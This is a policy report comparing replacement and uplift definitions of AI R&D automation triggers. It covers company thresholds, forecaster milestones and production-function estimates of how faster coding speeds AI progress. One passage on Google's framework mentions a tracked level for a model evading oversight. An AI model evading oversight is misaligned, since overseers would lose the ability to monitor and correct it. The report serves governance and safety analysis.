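# Autonomous replacement or human uplift: two ways to define a coding automation trigger

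## What are the two kinds of coding trigger, and what are they meant to warn of?

Much of the work of developing artificial intelligence (AI) is writing software. Researchers and engineers think of a change to a model or to how it learns, write code to test it, run the experiment on a large number of chips, and use the results to decide what to try next. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) divides this research and development (R&D) between two jobs. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments and decide who gets how much computing power. Research engineers write the code, fix bugs, keep long experiments from crashing and assemble the data. So far, AI appears to help most with the engineers' work, especially coding.

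Engineers use the current AI model to build a better one sooner, and that model then helps them more with the next. Toner and colleagues found that the leading companies already work this way, often with models they have not yet released. This loop matters because skilled people are scarce, while software is easy to copy. GovAI's briefing for policymakers, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, puts the number of people working on frontier AI R&D in the thousands. It says that automating their work could add the equivalent of millions more, and that years of progress might then fit into months.

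Whether the loop will run anything like that fast is in dispute. The experts at the workshop behind *When AI Builds AI* fell roughly into two camps, one expecting rapid progress towards near-complete automation and the other expecting a slower climb and an early plateau. The data of 2026 have not settled it. The think tank IFP noted that in August independent benchmarks from the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up in AI capabilities. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published the results of eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. It concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

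### Why a government would want notice

Faster progress gives everyone outside the companies less time to notice a dangerous capability and respond to it. More automated research means the people inside understand less of what their systems are doing. Toner and colleagues treat these as separate risks, and a country could face either one without much of the other.

Time is the scarcer resource for a state. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that it already takes years to understand a new technology's effects and respond to them, and that human institutions may not speed up just because AI does. Politicians have begun to talk in these terms. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI able to build itself without human control would bring the world to a "dangerous tipping point" (ITPro, *AI could soon operate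 without human control, Burnham warns*).

The acceleration could also happen without the public knowing, because a company might speed up greatly using models that nobody outside it has used. The first public sign would then be the finished product. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that outsiders and policymakers struggle to get a sense of the rate of progress, because most of the research happens inside the labs.

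A trigger is a condition that a company or government sets in advance and that, once met, obliges someone to report, review or add safeguards. Its main advantage is that it is set in advance. IFP, a think tank that favours such "if-then" rules, argues that people who disagree about how far automation will go might still agree on a threshold. A sceptic who expects AI never to reach it gives up little by agreeing. IFP also worries that, without such rules, the risks will arrive first and frightened legislators will improvise.

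Several AI companies have written such conditions into their safety policies. A government drafting one based on coding has to decide what should trigger it.

### One job, judged twice

The LessWrong post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* suggests an ordinary engineering task: writing a basic JavaScript interpreter, a program that runs JavaScript code. It estimates that a person without AI would need about 80 hours.

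A **replacement trigger** is met when an AI agent can do a defined body of engineering work with no human help. (An agent is a model that can act on a computer by opening files, running commands and testing what it has written.) To judge the interpreter this way, an examiner gives the agent a specification, leaves it to work alone, and later runs the finished program against a set of tests, which it either passes or fails. Repeating the exercise gives a success rate, and the 80 hours only describe the size of the job.

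An **uplift trigger** is met when AI multiplies the output of human engineers or researchers by a stated factor. To measure this, the examiner gives the same specification to an engineer who can use the agent, and times her. If she finishes in ten hours a job that would take eighty without the agent, the factor for that job is eight.

Either kind of trigger can fire without the other. Suppose the agent builds nearly all of the interpreter but always gets stuck at the same point, and an engineer who knows the problem needs two hours in total to brief the agent, get it past that point and check the result. The agent fails the replacement test every time, but the engineer works forty times as fast as before. Or suppose the agent succeeds alone on every attempt, but interpreters are a tiny part of the engineering department's work. A replacement trigger that covers only interpreters would then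 fire, even though the department's output had barely changed.

Both definitions require the drafter to specify details. A replacement trigger needs a list of tasks, a success rate and a budget, since an agent that needs an enormous amount of computing power to succeed has not replaced anyone in practice. An uplift trigger needs a baseline, because working eight times faster than with no AI is different from working eight times faster than with last year's AI. A baseline that moves forward every year would hide a steady rise in speed.

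The choice also reflects which danger the drafter has in mind. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, separates "weak" from "strong" recursion. In the weak form, AI is an input to making better AI, which the essay regards as long-standing practice. Its author wants laws against AI controlling the development of its successors with little or no practical human oversight. A drafter who shares that view will lean towards a replacement trigger, while one who worries mainly about running out of time has reason to care about uplift even while people remain firmly in charge.

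### Three quantities under one name

"Uplift" sounds like a single number. In practice people use the word for at least three.

**Coding uplift** is the factor by which AI raises the code an engineer produces per hour spent coding. **Researcher uplift** is the factor by which AI raises a researcher's total useful output, including coding. Researcher uplift is normally smaller because coding is only part of a researcher's work. If a researcher codes for 20 hours of a 40-hour week and AI makes her coding four times faster, the coding takes five hours and the whole week's work takes 25, so her researcher uplift is 1.6.

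Some of the extra code is also worth little. In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) gave the example of a researcher who has AI build an interactive dashboard for her data. The time saving looks enormous because building it by hand would have taken far longer, but the dashboard was never very necessary for the project.

**Overall speed-up** is the factor by which AI raises the pace of AI progress. It depends on computing power as well as labour, because an experiment that needs a thousand chips for a week still needs them however quickly someone writes the code. Calculating it also requires agreement on how to measure progress, which is harder than it sounds. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) was a pilot study that asked people to predict the effects of a threefold acceleration, and its organisers first had to work out with outside experts what "3X acceleration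 of progress" would mean.

The three quantities differ enough that the choice between them can decide whether a trigger goes off. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but cautioned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In the simplest model in Kwa (2026), a METR research note, a coding uplift of eight corresponds to a researcher uplift of about 2.8 and a speed-up of the whole R&D process of about 1.8, assuming the new code is as good as the old. Kwa presents these figures as a personal view with which some colleagues disagree, and the true numbers may well be lower. On these figures, a law that said only "uplift of two" would have taken effect long ago if a court read it as coding uplift, fairly recently if it meant researcher uplift, and not yet if it meant the speed-up of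 the whole R&D process.

Something similar has already happened outside the law. Anthropic's document accompanying its Mythos Preview model in April 2026 drew on a staff survey in which the median answer was a fourfold gain in output. It also put the acceleration of the company's overall progress well short of a doubling, which is compatible with the survey result. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected that readers could not tell what the fourfold figure measured. If it meant that every employee worked four times faster at everything, which is one natural reading, the essay would have cut its median forecast for the automation of coding from four years to about 1.3 years. Its own best guess for that kind of speedup was around 1.55 times, with low confidence.

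### Sooner, or more at once

A trigger based on researcher uplift is still ambiguous, because uplift can be serial or parallel. **Serial uplift** means people finish the same work sooner. Kwa defines a serial uplift of X as AI being as useful as making all researchers X times faster at all their activities. **Parallel uplift** means people get more work done at once, with AI being as useful as having X times as many researchers, each working at the old speed.

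Serial and parallel uplift are not interchangeable. Ten engineers cannot finish the 80-hour interpreter in eight hours, because the part that runs a program depends on the part that reads it, and they would spend much of their time agreeing on how the parts fit. They could, however, build ten different interpreters in two weeks. Research has the same constraint when one experiment has to finish before anyone can design the next, which helps explain why Redwood Research rates a parallel uplift of a given size as much less useful than a serial one. GovAI's figure of millions of extra researchers describes parallel uplift, not how much faster research would go.

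Ordinary measurements tend to mix the two. In February 2026, METR (2026) estimated its own staff's time savings by dividing the time their tasks would have taken without AI by the time they spent on them with AI. If someone ran several agents during the same ten minutes, METR counted those minutes once. This is a fair way to count human attention, but an engineer who runs five agents at once can show a large saving even if no single task finishes sooner.

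Asking people directly does not cleanly separate serial from parallel gains either. METR's survey asked a serial question (how many months would last month's work have taken you without AI?) and a parallel one (how many copies of you, without AI, would your team have to hire?). METR expected higher answers to the parallel question, since splitting work among people makes it less efficient, but found no clear sign of this difference.

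### What a good trigger has to do

Three tests follow from what the warning is for.

A coding trigger should go off only when AI is speeding up AI development. METR's November assessment found Anthropic's R&D advancing mainly with AI as an assistant, so a trigger that requires an agent to work without help could miss a real change of pace. An uplift trigger can instead give a false alarm. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive, while the company's benchmark scores were rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR gave the polls very little weight, partly because a gain for one person is not a gain for the whole company.

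*Somebody must be able to measure whether the trigger has been met, and the government must be able to see the result.* Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, found no systematic reporting from the frontier labs on how much of their research AI carries out. Even when Anthropic invited an inspection, for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster. A government could demand more than the public gets, but it would still have to interpret what it received, and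 METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to do that.

*A trigger must go off early enough to act on.* METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how easily a warning can come late. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. METR published this judgement sixteen weeks later, on 5 November. If the pace of progress has doubled, as much progress could happen in those sixteen weeks as used to take more than seven months.

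The tests conflict. Overall speed-up passes the first test by definition, but evaluators can estimate it only from models a company has already built. Chan and colleagues class tests of what AI can do as leading indicators, which makes such tests attractive for early warning, but caution that benchmark results may not reflect how much automation is actually happening. Going off early also has a downside, which is small if the trigger only requires a company to file a report and large if it requires the company to stop work. A government therefore has to ask whether it would get a more reliable and timely warning by measuring what an agent can do alone, how much more people get done with its help, or some combination of the two.

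## How have companies and forecasters worded the two?

A government drafting a trigger could borrow wording from the safety policies of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which set thresholds for AI research. The companies promise safeguards once a model reaches those thresholds. Forecasters have also defined milestones, mostly to argue about dates. These milestones don't oblige anyone to act, but forecasters need to be able to tell later whether they were right, so they often include numbers that the companies leave out.

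Few of these definitions cover coding alone. The companies mostly write about "research" or "AI development", so a drafter who wanted a trigger for coding only would have to narrow that wording.

### Replacing the engineers

The most exact replacement definition comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress that a group of forecasters published in April 2025. The scenario's technical supplement, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), defines its central milestone, the **superhuman coder**. A company has one when it could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks on average 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

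For a company with 200 engineers, that means 6,000 agents. If the work divided up perfectly, they would produce as much code as 180,000 copies of its best engineer. The 5% limit excludes a system that can code this well only by using chips that the experiments need. The speed requirement applies to finishing tasks, so time spent debugging counts. The agents must also be able to handle work in any researcher's specialism. The definition doesn't require them to think up experiments or decide which to run first, although Lifland and Jurkovic expected the first superhuman coder to judge research ideas at least as well as a middling researcher at a leading company.

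Both factors of 30 compare an agent with an engineer. They could be mistaken for uplift, which compares an engineer's work with and without AI. A company could have a superhuman coder and still see little extra output from its researchers if they were waiting for experiments to finish.

Even a definition this exact is hard to turn into a test. Lifland and Jurkovic wanted to forecast the date using METR's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human working time) that an agent completes at a given success rate, so they had to decide how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need. Although they agreed on the definition, their central estimates differed by a factor of 80. Jurkovic's was a month and a half, and Lifland's was ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years.

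The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, later adopted a weaker milestone called the **automated coder**, an AI that can take over all of a leading company's coding. It does not have to be 30 times as fast or run in 30 times the numbers. The 2025 forecast gives a rough idea of how much earlier this milestone might arrive. Lifland and Jurkovic started from an agent that handles a company's real projects at human cost and speed. They estimated that meeting both 30-fold requirements as well would take another six to seven months at the 2024 rate of progress, while two professional forecasters estimated more than thirteen. These estimates had very wide ranges, but a lead of several months is a good reason to prefer the weaker milestone for early warning.

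Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) sets a replacement threshold for whole research teams. A model reaches "ML R&D automation level 1" (ML is machine learning) when it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that works on improving AI capabilities, at about the same total cost. This covers more than coding, since a research team also chooses its experiments and interprets the results. It is less demanding about speed, because a model that only matched the team's pace and cost would qualify.

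The word "any" is ambiguous. It most naturally means that the model could replace whichever team you pick, including the best one, but it could also mean that replacing one team somewhere in the company is enough, which might happen years earlier. "Fully" rules out a team in which nine people out of ten hand over their work and the tenth still chooses what to investigate, however much the team's output has grown. The company also decides for itself how to divide its staff into teams.

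Until Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, one of the policy's thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The remote condition excludes work that must be done on site. Replacing one junior employee is in most respects a much lower bar than replacing a Google research team, but a junior researcher also remembers what went wrong last month, notices when an instruction makes no sense and gets better at the job. An agent could beat a junior researcher on every coding test and still be unable to do the job. The job also changes once juniors delegate their coding to agents, because entry-level work then means checking what the agents wrote.

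OpenAI has a similar-sounding but less demanding target. In September 2026 it announced that it had built an "automated research intern". According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people direct this system and give it clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher days. Because someone still has to define the tasks, the intern would have failed Anthropic's old test. The intern is a company goal, and meeting it doesn't trigger any safeguards. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

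### Multiplying what people do

OpenAI defines its High safety threshold for AI self-improvement in terms of uplift. Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model reaches this threshold when its impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024.

This test measures a model's effect, and a model that could do an engineer's job would have none if nobody used it. The phrase "every researcher" also suggests that a large gain for a few enthusiasts is not enough, and use inside OpenAI is very uneven. Help Net Security reported that by mid-August, the median researcher who used coding agents was consuming more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while researchers at the 90th percentile were consuming more than $7,000.

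OpenAI did not attach a multiplier to High, but the example of the researcher who codes for half her week gives a rough ceiling. If an assistant did all her coding without supervision, she could spend the whole week on her other work and do twice as much research. Real assistants need briefing and checking, so for her High would mean a researcher uplift below two. Giving everyone an extra engineer is also parallel uplift, because it adds workers without making anyone think faster.

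The High threshold depends on what the work is worth, so counting assistants isn't enough to tell whether it has been met. OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every eight hours of human labour, but this may not equal three assistants per person, because a day of agent effort may be worth much more or much less than a day's work by a mid-career engineer.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, specifies a multiplier, which OpenAI does not. He defines AI as accelerating research labour X times if it is as useful to an AI company as having its employees run X times faster, which makes the multiplier a serial measure. He allows the company to spend as much on running the AI as on salaries, and gives staff a reasonable period (he suggests six months) to learn to work with it. His baseline is the AI publicly available in January 2023.

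Greenblatt deliberately limits his wording to labour, because how much faster labour speeds up AI progress depends on factors such as chip supply, which people dispute and which reveal little about how capable the model is. He has also suggested a narrower version for engineering alone, which is met when AI is as useful as making research engineers X times more productive. This is the closest wording here to a coding uplift trigger, and an examiner could in principle test it with a controlled trial.

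One objection to the broader version is hard to answer. AI companies now train models partly on material that other models generate and grade, in quantities no human staff could produce. Without those models, employees might be unable to build today's systems at all, even if they worked twice as fast. Under a strict reading of the definition, some fairly old models would then count as more than doubling research labour, which nobody intended. Greenblatt proposed counting only work that employees would otherwise do themselves. His critic replied that this could undercount AI's contribution, because an AI that was mediocre at human tasks but superb at mass-producing training exercises might set off a very fast acceleration while scoring below two.

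### Speeding up progress itself

Google's other research threshold, "ML R&D acceleration level 1", is based on the pace of AI progress rather than on the workforce, which makes it an overall speed-up in this report's terms. A model reaches it when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and AI progress has sped up substantially from historical rates. Google gives no factor for "substantially" and no years for "historical rates". It is also unclear whether the progress is Google's or the whole field's.

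The phrase "has been used" means the warning comes late, because the acceleration must already have happened. The first version of the framework, in May 2024, covered a model that *could* significantly accelerate research at a leading lab if widely deployed, and gave a tripling of algorithmic progress as an example. The current text has neither the number nor the word "could". Google DeepMind (2025) said its September 2025 revision sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that warrant the strictest governance. For this threshold, the changes since 2024 have made the text harder to apply early and harder for an outsider to check.

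The April 2026 revision introduced "tracked capability levels", a lower tier meant to catch significant risks before they become severe. The only tracked level in this part of the framework concerns a model's ability to understand its situation and evade oversight, so the acceleration threshold has no lower-tier version. For research speed, Google relies on internal "alert thresholds", which are supposed to show that a model is getting close, but the framework gives no values for them.

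Anthropic was far more specific. In the 2025 version of its policy, the higher research threshold was the ability to cause a "dramatic acceleration" in effective scaling, which it explained as fitting two years of progress, at the average rate from early 2018 to early 2024, into one. Anthropic measured this progress in effective compute, which treats a better algorithm as extra computing power. It estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year, so two years' growth would be 35 × 35, or 1,225-fold, which it rounded to a thousandfold increase in a single year.

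A number like this makes checking much easier, but effective compute also rises when a company buys more chips. A year of extraordinary spending could therefore produce the thousandfold increase with very little contribution from AI, and someone would still have to work out the cause.

### Definitions that join both kinds

In the 2025 text, either of two conditions is enough to reach OpenAI's **Critical** level. One is a superhuman research scientist agent, which is replacement. The other is a generational improvement in models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is the step from its o1 model to its o3 model, shortened to about four weeks. OpenAI called the agent a leading indicator and the faster progress a lagging one, so the first serves as an early warning and the second as a backup.

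The backstop triggers very late. If "several months" means three, the company will have made fifteen months of progress at the 2024 rate before the condition is met. The requirement guards against a false alarm from one lucky model, but a government would probably not want to wait that long.

OpenAI's early warning sign for Critical, a superhuman research scientist agent, would not come especially early, because the agent has to do the thinking as well as the coding. Between High (good assistants for everyone) and Critical there is a wide range in which agents do nearly all the engineering while people still choose the direction. The automated coder falls in this range.

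Anthropic's rewritten policy of February 2026 combines replacement and uplift more closely. It dropped the entry-level researcher as a benchmark and covers AI that can fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in AI and certain other fields. The word "otherwise" makes full automation one form of dramatic acceleration, so a company cannot avoid the threshold by keeping a few people involved. But the threshold now depends almost entirely on what counts as "dramatically", and whether Anthropic has crossed it is in dispute.

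### Baseline, scope and timing

| Definition | Kind | Compared with | What it covers | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (Lifland and Jurkovic) | Replacement | The company's best engineer | Coding for AI research | Once the AI has the ability |
| Automated coder (AI Futures Project) | Replacement | The company's coding staff | All coding | Once the AI has the ability |
| Automation level 1 (Google) | Replacement | A Google research team, at similar cost | All of the team's work | Once the AI has the ability |
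| Entry-level researcher (Anthropic, until February 2026) | Replacement | One junior remote researcher | The whole job | Once the AI has the ability |
| High (OpenAI) | Researcher uplift | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 | Help worth one engineer each | Once researchers feel the effect |
| Labour acceleration (Greenblatt) | Researcher uplift | Staff with the public AI of January 2023 | Work that staff would otherwise do | After a period of adoption |
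| Acceleration level 1 (Google) | Overall speed-up | "Historical rates", with no dates | AI progress | After progress has sped up |
| Dramatic acceleration (Anthropic, 2025 text) | Overall speed-up | The average for 2018 to 2024 | Growth in effective compute | When observed or projected |
| Critical (OpenAI) | Replacement or overall speed-up | Progress in 2024, for the speed-up | Research as a whole | At once for the agent, after several months for the speed-up |

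The replacement definitions measure AI against a person, which is not a fixed standard because "the company's best engineer" improves with her tools. An engineer in 2026 who has never worked with AI is also hard to find. The uplift and speed-up definitions need a baseline date instead. Suppose AI had already made researchers 1.3 times as productive by 2024 and now makes them 2.6 times as productive as they would be without AI. Their uplift since 2024 is then a factor of two, so a trigger set at 2.5 would be met if the baseline is no AI but not if it is 2024.

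Fixed dates have practical problems too. OpenAI's High threshold refers to how its own researchers worked in 2024, and anyone hired since has no record from that year to compare against. Anthropic's 2018 to 2024 average is a firmer baseline, but it differs from the one behind METR's finding that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. The two comparisons would agree only if Anthropic's pace in 2025 had been close to the older average.

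Google, Greenblatt and *AI 2027* all include cost limits in their definitions. OpenAI's definition of High does not, so a model could in theory qualify even if it cost more to run than the engineers it replaces. I would add a cost limit before using that definition in a law, which is easy to do.

Google also recommends stronger protection against theft for automation (level 4 on a scale based on work by the research organisation RAND) than for acceleration (level 3). It expects acceleration to come from models embedded in a company's working methods, so a thief who stole only the model would gain less. A stolen model that could replace a research team might let anyone with enough chips make rapid AI progress alone. For both thresholds, Google requires a safety case before it releases the model or puts it to high-risk internal use. It does not require a halt to further development, whereas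 OpenAI's 2025 framework requires one at Critical until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

Google explained in its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro that it keeps separate thresholds because acceleration and automation would probably appear together, but each could raise some of the risks by itself. I think that is right, and it is a good argument against a government choosing one wording and ignoring the other.

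### What the companies have declared

OpenAI has now announced that a released model meets its uplift threshold. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) stated that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached High for self-improvement. (A system card is the safety document a company publishes alongside a model.) OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, rates GPT-6.2 Astra High and its sibling GPT-6.2 Sol below High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

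The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quoted more of the passage, in which OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra the first model it is "deploying externally" that meets the threshold. This wording leaves open whether an unreleased model met the threshold earlier, which a government would want to know. It also means that GPT-6 Astra, the flagship OpenAI released in September, was not rated High, even though the company announced its automated research intern that same month.

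The evidence does not match the definition of High very well, which is about how much a model helps people. The five tests that thezvi listed from the card mostly measure what the model achieves by itself. It has to find out why a past OpenAI experiment failed, write a faster version of a small program for an OpenAI chip, cut the time needed to train a small language model, improve an already trained model within a fixed budget, and build models for machine learning competitions. Good scores make it plausible that Astra helps each researcher as much as an engineer would, but they cannot establish it because none of the tests involves a researcher. Thezvi thought the tests were too limited to give a great picture, but good enough when combined with experience of using the model inside the company.

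The models Astra and Sol had very similar scores on OpenAI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, but differed substantially on several other tests. A trigger tied to the index might have given the same result for both.

Google has reportedly rated Gemini 4 Argon, the frontier model it announced at the end of September, below both of its research thresholds. An outsider could at least check the automation rating by looking for a Google research team that has handed over all its work to AI. The acceleration rating is harder to check because Google gives no speedup factor or starting date for that threshold.

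## How much does faster coding speed up AI progress?

A government that adopts a coding trigger cares about the pace of AI development, which depends only partly on coding. Faster coding has to lead to more research, and that research has to lead to better models, with some of the gain lost at each step. Economists and forecasters have written formulas for both steps, most of them simple enough to work through by hand.

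### The work left to people

If AI does part of a job instantly, people still need as long as before for the rest, which limits how much faster the whole job can go. If people keep half of the work, the gain cannot exceed a factor of 2. If they keep a tenth, the limit is 10, and if they keep a hundredth, it is 100. This is **Amdahl's law**, which comes from a 1967 paper about parallel processors. *AI's most important number has never been measured* explains that the gain converges to 1/f as the rest gets faster, where f is the fraction of the work that nobody can speed up.

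When AI is fast but not instant, the formula is:

speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f) / s)

Here s is how many times faster the rest of the work goes. For the researcher who codes for half of her week, f is 0.5, and coding four times faster gives an overall speedup of 1 / (0.5 + 0.125) = 1.6, as before. Coding forty times faster would raise it only to 1.95.

The last few per cent of automation therefore matter most. Automating the first half of the work raises the ceiling on the speedup from 1x to 2x. Going from 90% to 99% raises it from 10x to 100x, although an official tracking AI's share of the work would see an increase of only nine percentage points.

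*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models both ways to speed up AI research. In the model, better technology lets AI do more research per unit of computing power on the tasks it can already handle, which raises s in Amdahl's law. It also lowers f, the share of tasks that only people can do, and only this second change raises the limit on the overall speedup.

That human share may be hard to eliminate. Liang (2026) models a project as a long list of small decisions, some of which are new to the agent and need human judgement. People have to specify, check and correct the work, and the effort this takes grows with the size of the project. A better agent reduces the human hours, but a project twice as large still takes twice as many. In this model, human effort stops growing with project size only when no novel decisions are left, and there is no gradual transition.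 The model is deliberately simple, but if it is roughly right, human effort will still grow with project size when an agent does 99% of the engineering, which is a reason to keep a replacement trigger even when uplift is already high.

Amdahl's law also assumes that every project needs the same mix of tasks as before, but people change the mix when one task gets easier. A researcher who can get code with almost no effort might test an idea in an afternoon instead of arguing about it for a week. The extra code then replaces some of the thinking and talking, so she speeds up by more than the law predicts.

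### From more code to more research

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. Kwa used two of them in July 2026 to estimate what Anthropic's code output implied about its research. The simpler one, called Cobb-Douglas, is:

research output = code^b × other work^(1 − b)

The exponent b is the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. Now let AI multiply the amount of code by M and give no help with anything else. The other work is the same before and after, so it cancels out, and researcher uplift U is:

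U = M^b

Anthropic's figure for M in the second quarter of 2026, relative to 2021–2024, is 8. If b is one half, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

The uplift depends heavily on b. Kwa chose one half because it was about the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he is quite unsure of it. If researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding, the same eightfold rise gives an uplift of only 1.9, compared with 4.3 if they spent 70%.

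Cobb-Douglas also fixes how well extra code can make up for a shortage of everything else. The more general formula, with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), lets this vary:

U = [b × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − b)]^(1 / (σ − 1))

In this formula, g is coding uplift and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is 0, extra code is useless without a matching increase in other work, and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. When σ is 1, it becomes Cobb-Douglas. Above 1, code is a fairly good substitute for other work. For the researcher whose coding goes four times faster, a σ of 0 gives the overall uplift of 1.6, and a σ of 1 gives 2.

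Nobody outside Anthropic knows g, because the company reported how much code people produced and not how long they spent on it. But the two are linked by M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1), so for any σ the eightfold figure determines both g and U. Kwa worked through a range of values:

| σ | Coding uplift needed for eight times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
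| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

If researchers produce about eight times as much code, their uplift barely depends on how well code substitutes for other work (σ). METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* explains that two effects cancel. If code is a poor substitute, researchers spend less time coding, so they must be coding extremely fast to produce eight times as much, but each extra line is worth less. If code is a good substitute, they spend more time coding, so less of the eightfold increase comes from speed.

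This is partly luck, because the effects cancel almost exactly when code output has grown about 7.4-fold, which happens to be close to 8. For a twentyfold rise, the same formulas give a researcher uplift of about 3.4 when σ is 0.5 and about 6 when σ is 2. As agents write more code, a regulator will be able to infer less about research from the amount of code.

The eightfold figure is also evidence against the strictest reading of Amdahl's law. If code and other work had to grow at the same rate and people spent half their time on each, total code could at most double, however fast they wrote it. Kwa goes further and rules out any σ below 0.5, because researchers are probably coding less than 23 times as fast as before and spending more than 17% of their time on it. This reasoning depends on researchers using their time sensibly, and a sceptic can accept the same numbers but conclude that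 much of the new code is a waste of time.

### Eight times as much of what?

Some people at METR disagree with Kwa's calculation, mostly about whether a line of code written in 2026 is worth as much as an older one.

AI tends to write longer code. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten developers added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa takes 1.83 as a central value and calls it sketchy. If it applied to Anthropic, the real increase in code would be about 4.4-fold instead of eightfold. Researcher uplift would then be between 1.84 and 2.08, in a version of the model where AI helps less with high-stakes code than with the rest. (Without any correction for length, that version gives 2.33 to 2.66.)

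He doubts that longer code explains much more than a factor of two of the increase. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, and the later models did not seem much wordier. But he concedes that researchers who have no time to read their code might let it bloat.

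Some of the code, like the dashboard in METR's survey, is barely useful. Someone might write such code more than 20 times faster than by hand, but it is worth only 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code. The CES model partly accounts for this, because extra code loses value quickly when σ is low.

People may also code more than the research needs, because coding with agents is often more fun than coding used to be. A company-wide count includes people who don't do research, and if the gains were concentrated among them, research would have sped up less.

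Nate Rush, who commented on a draft of the note, thought these problems could invalidate the argument. If AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic is producing only about 2.5 times as much real code. Taking the square root gives an uplift of about 1.6. Rush found it plausible that AI doubles a single researcher's output, but he objected to drawing such a strong conclusion from one metric.

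There are also reasons to go higher. The calculation assumes that AI gives no help outside coding. If AI made the other half of the job just 1.3 times as productive, the result would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa's central estimate for coding agents alone is about 2.5. Because so little is known about b or the quality of the code, a regulator could reasonably treat anything from 1.5 to 3 as consistent with the eightfold figure.

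### From more research to faster progress

Even a researcher who works three times as fast has to wait for her experiments. Ryan Greenblatt, in the Redwood Research essay on Anthropic's staff survey, starts from the case where a company's employees all work X times faster and it also has X times as much computing power for experiments. Its research should then go X times faster. If only one of the two increases, the gain is smaller, and his rough formula for it is:

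R&D speed-up = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour here means serial researcher uplift, and compute means growth in computing power for experiments. With no extra computing power, a researcher uplift of 2.83 speeds up R&D by a factor of 1.77. Doubling the pace of R&D requires a researcher uplift of 3.52.

The exponents are guesses. Greenblatt finds 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute somewhat plausible, but also 0.3 for labour and 0.7 for compute. Doubling the pace of R&D takes a researcher uplift of about 2.7 if labour's exponent is 0.7, and about 10 if it is 0.3. He trusts the formula only for increases below about thirtyfold. The formula measures research effort, so the pace of discovery would rise by less if new ideas were getting harder to find.

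AI progress comes from training models on more chips as well as from better research, and Greenblatt attributes roughly a third of progress to the additional chips. Including this reduces the speed-up from 1.77 to about 1.5, and doubling the overall pace of progress then requires a researcher uplift of about 5.3. *My picture of the present in AI* applies the same kind of discount to a lower starting figure. It estimates that making engineering 1.6 times faster makes AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster.

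In April 2026, Anthropic made a far more conservative estimate, that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it was then observing. That would be about fortyfold if the fourfold uplift from its survey is the right starting point. In Greenblatt's formula, this corresponds to a labour exponent of about 0.25, just below the range he considers plausible. He was very sceptical of the claim and said that Anthropic should publish its modelling or have an outsider review it. He estimates that the uplift needed for the same doubling in the AI Futures Project's model is around eightfold.

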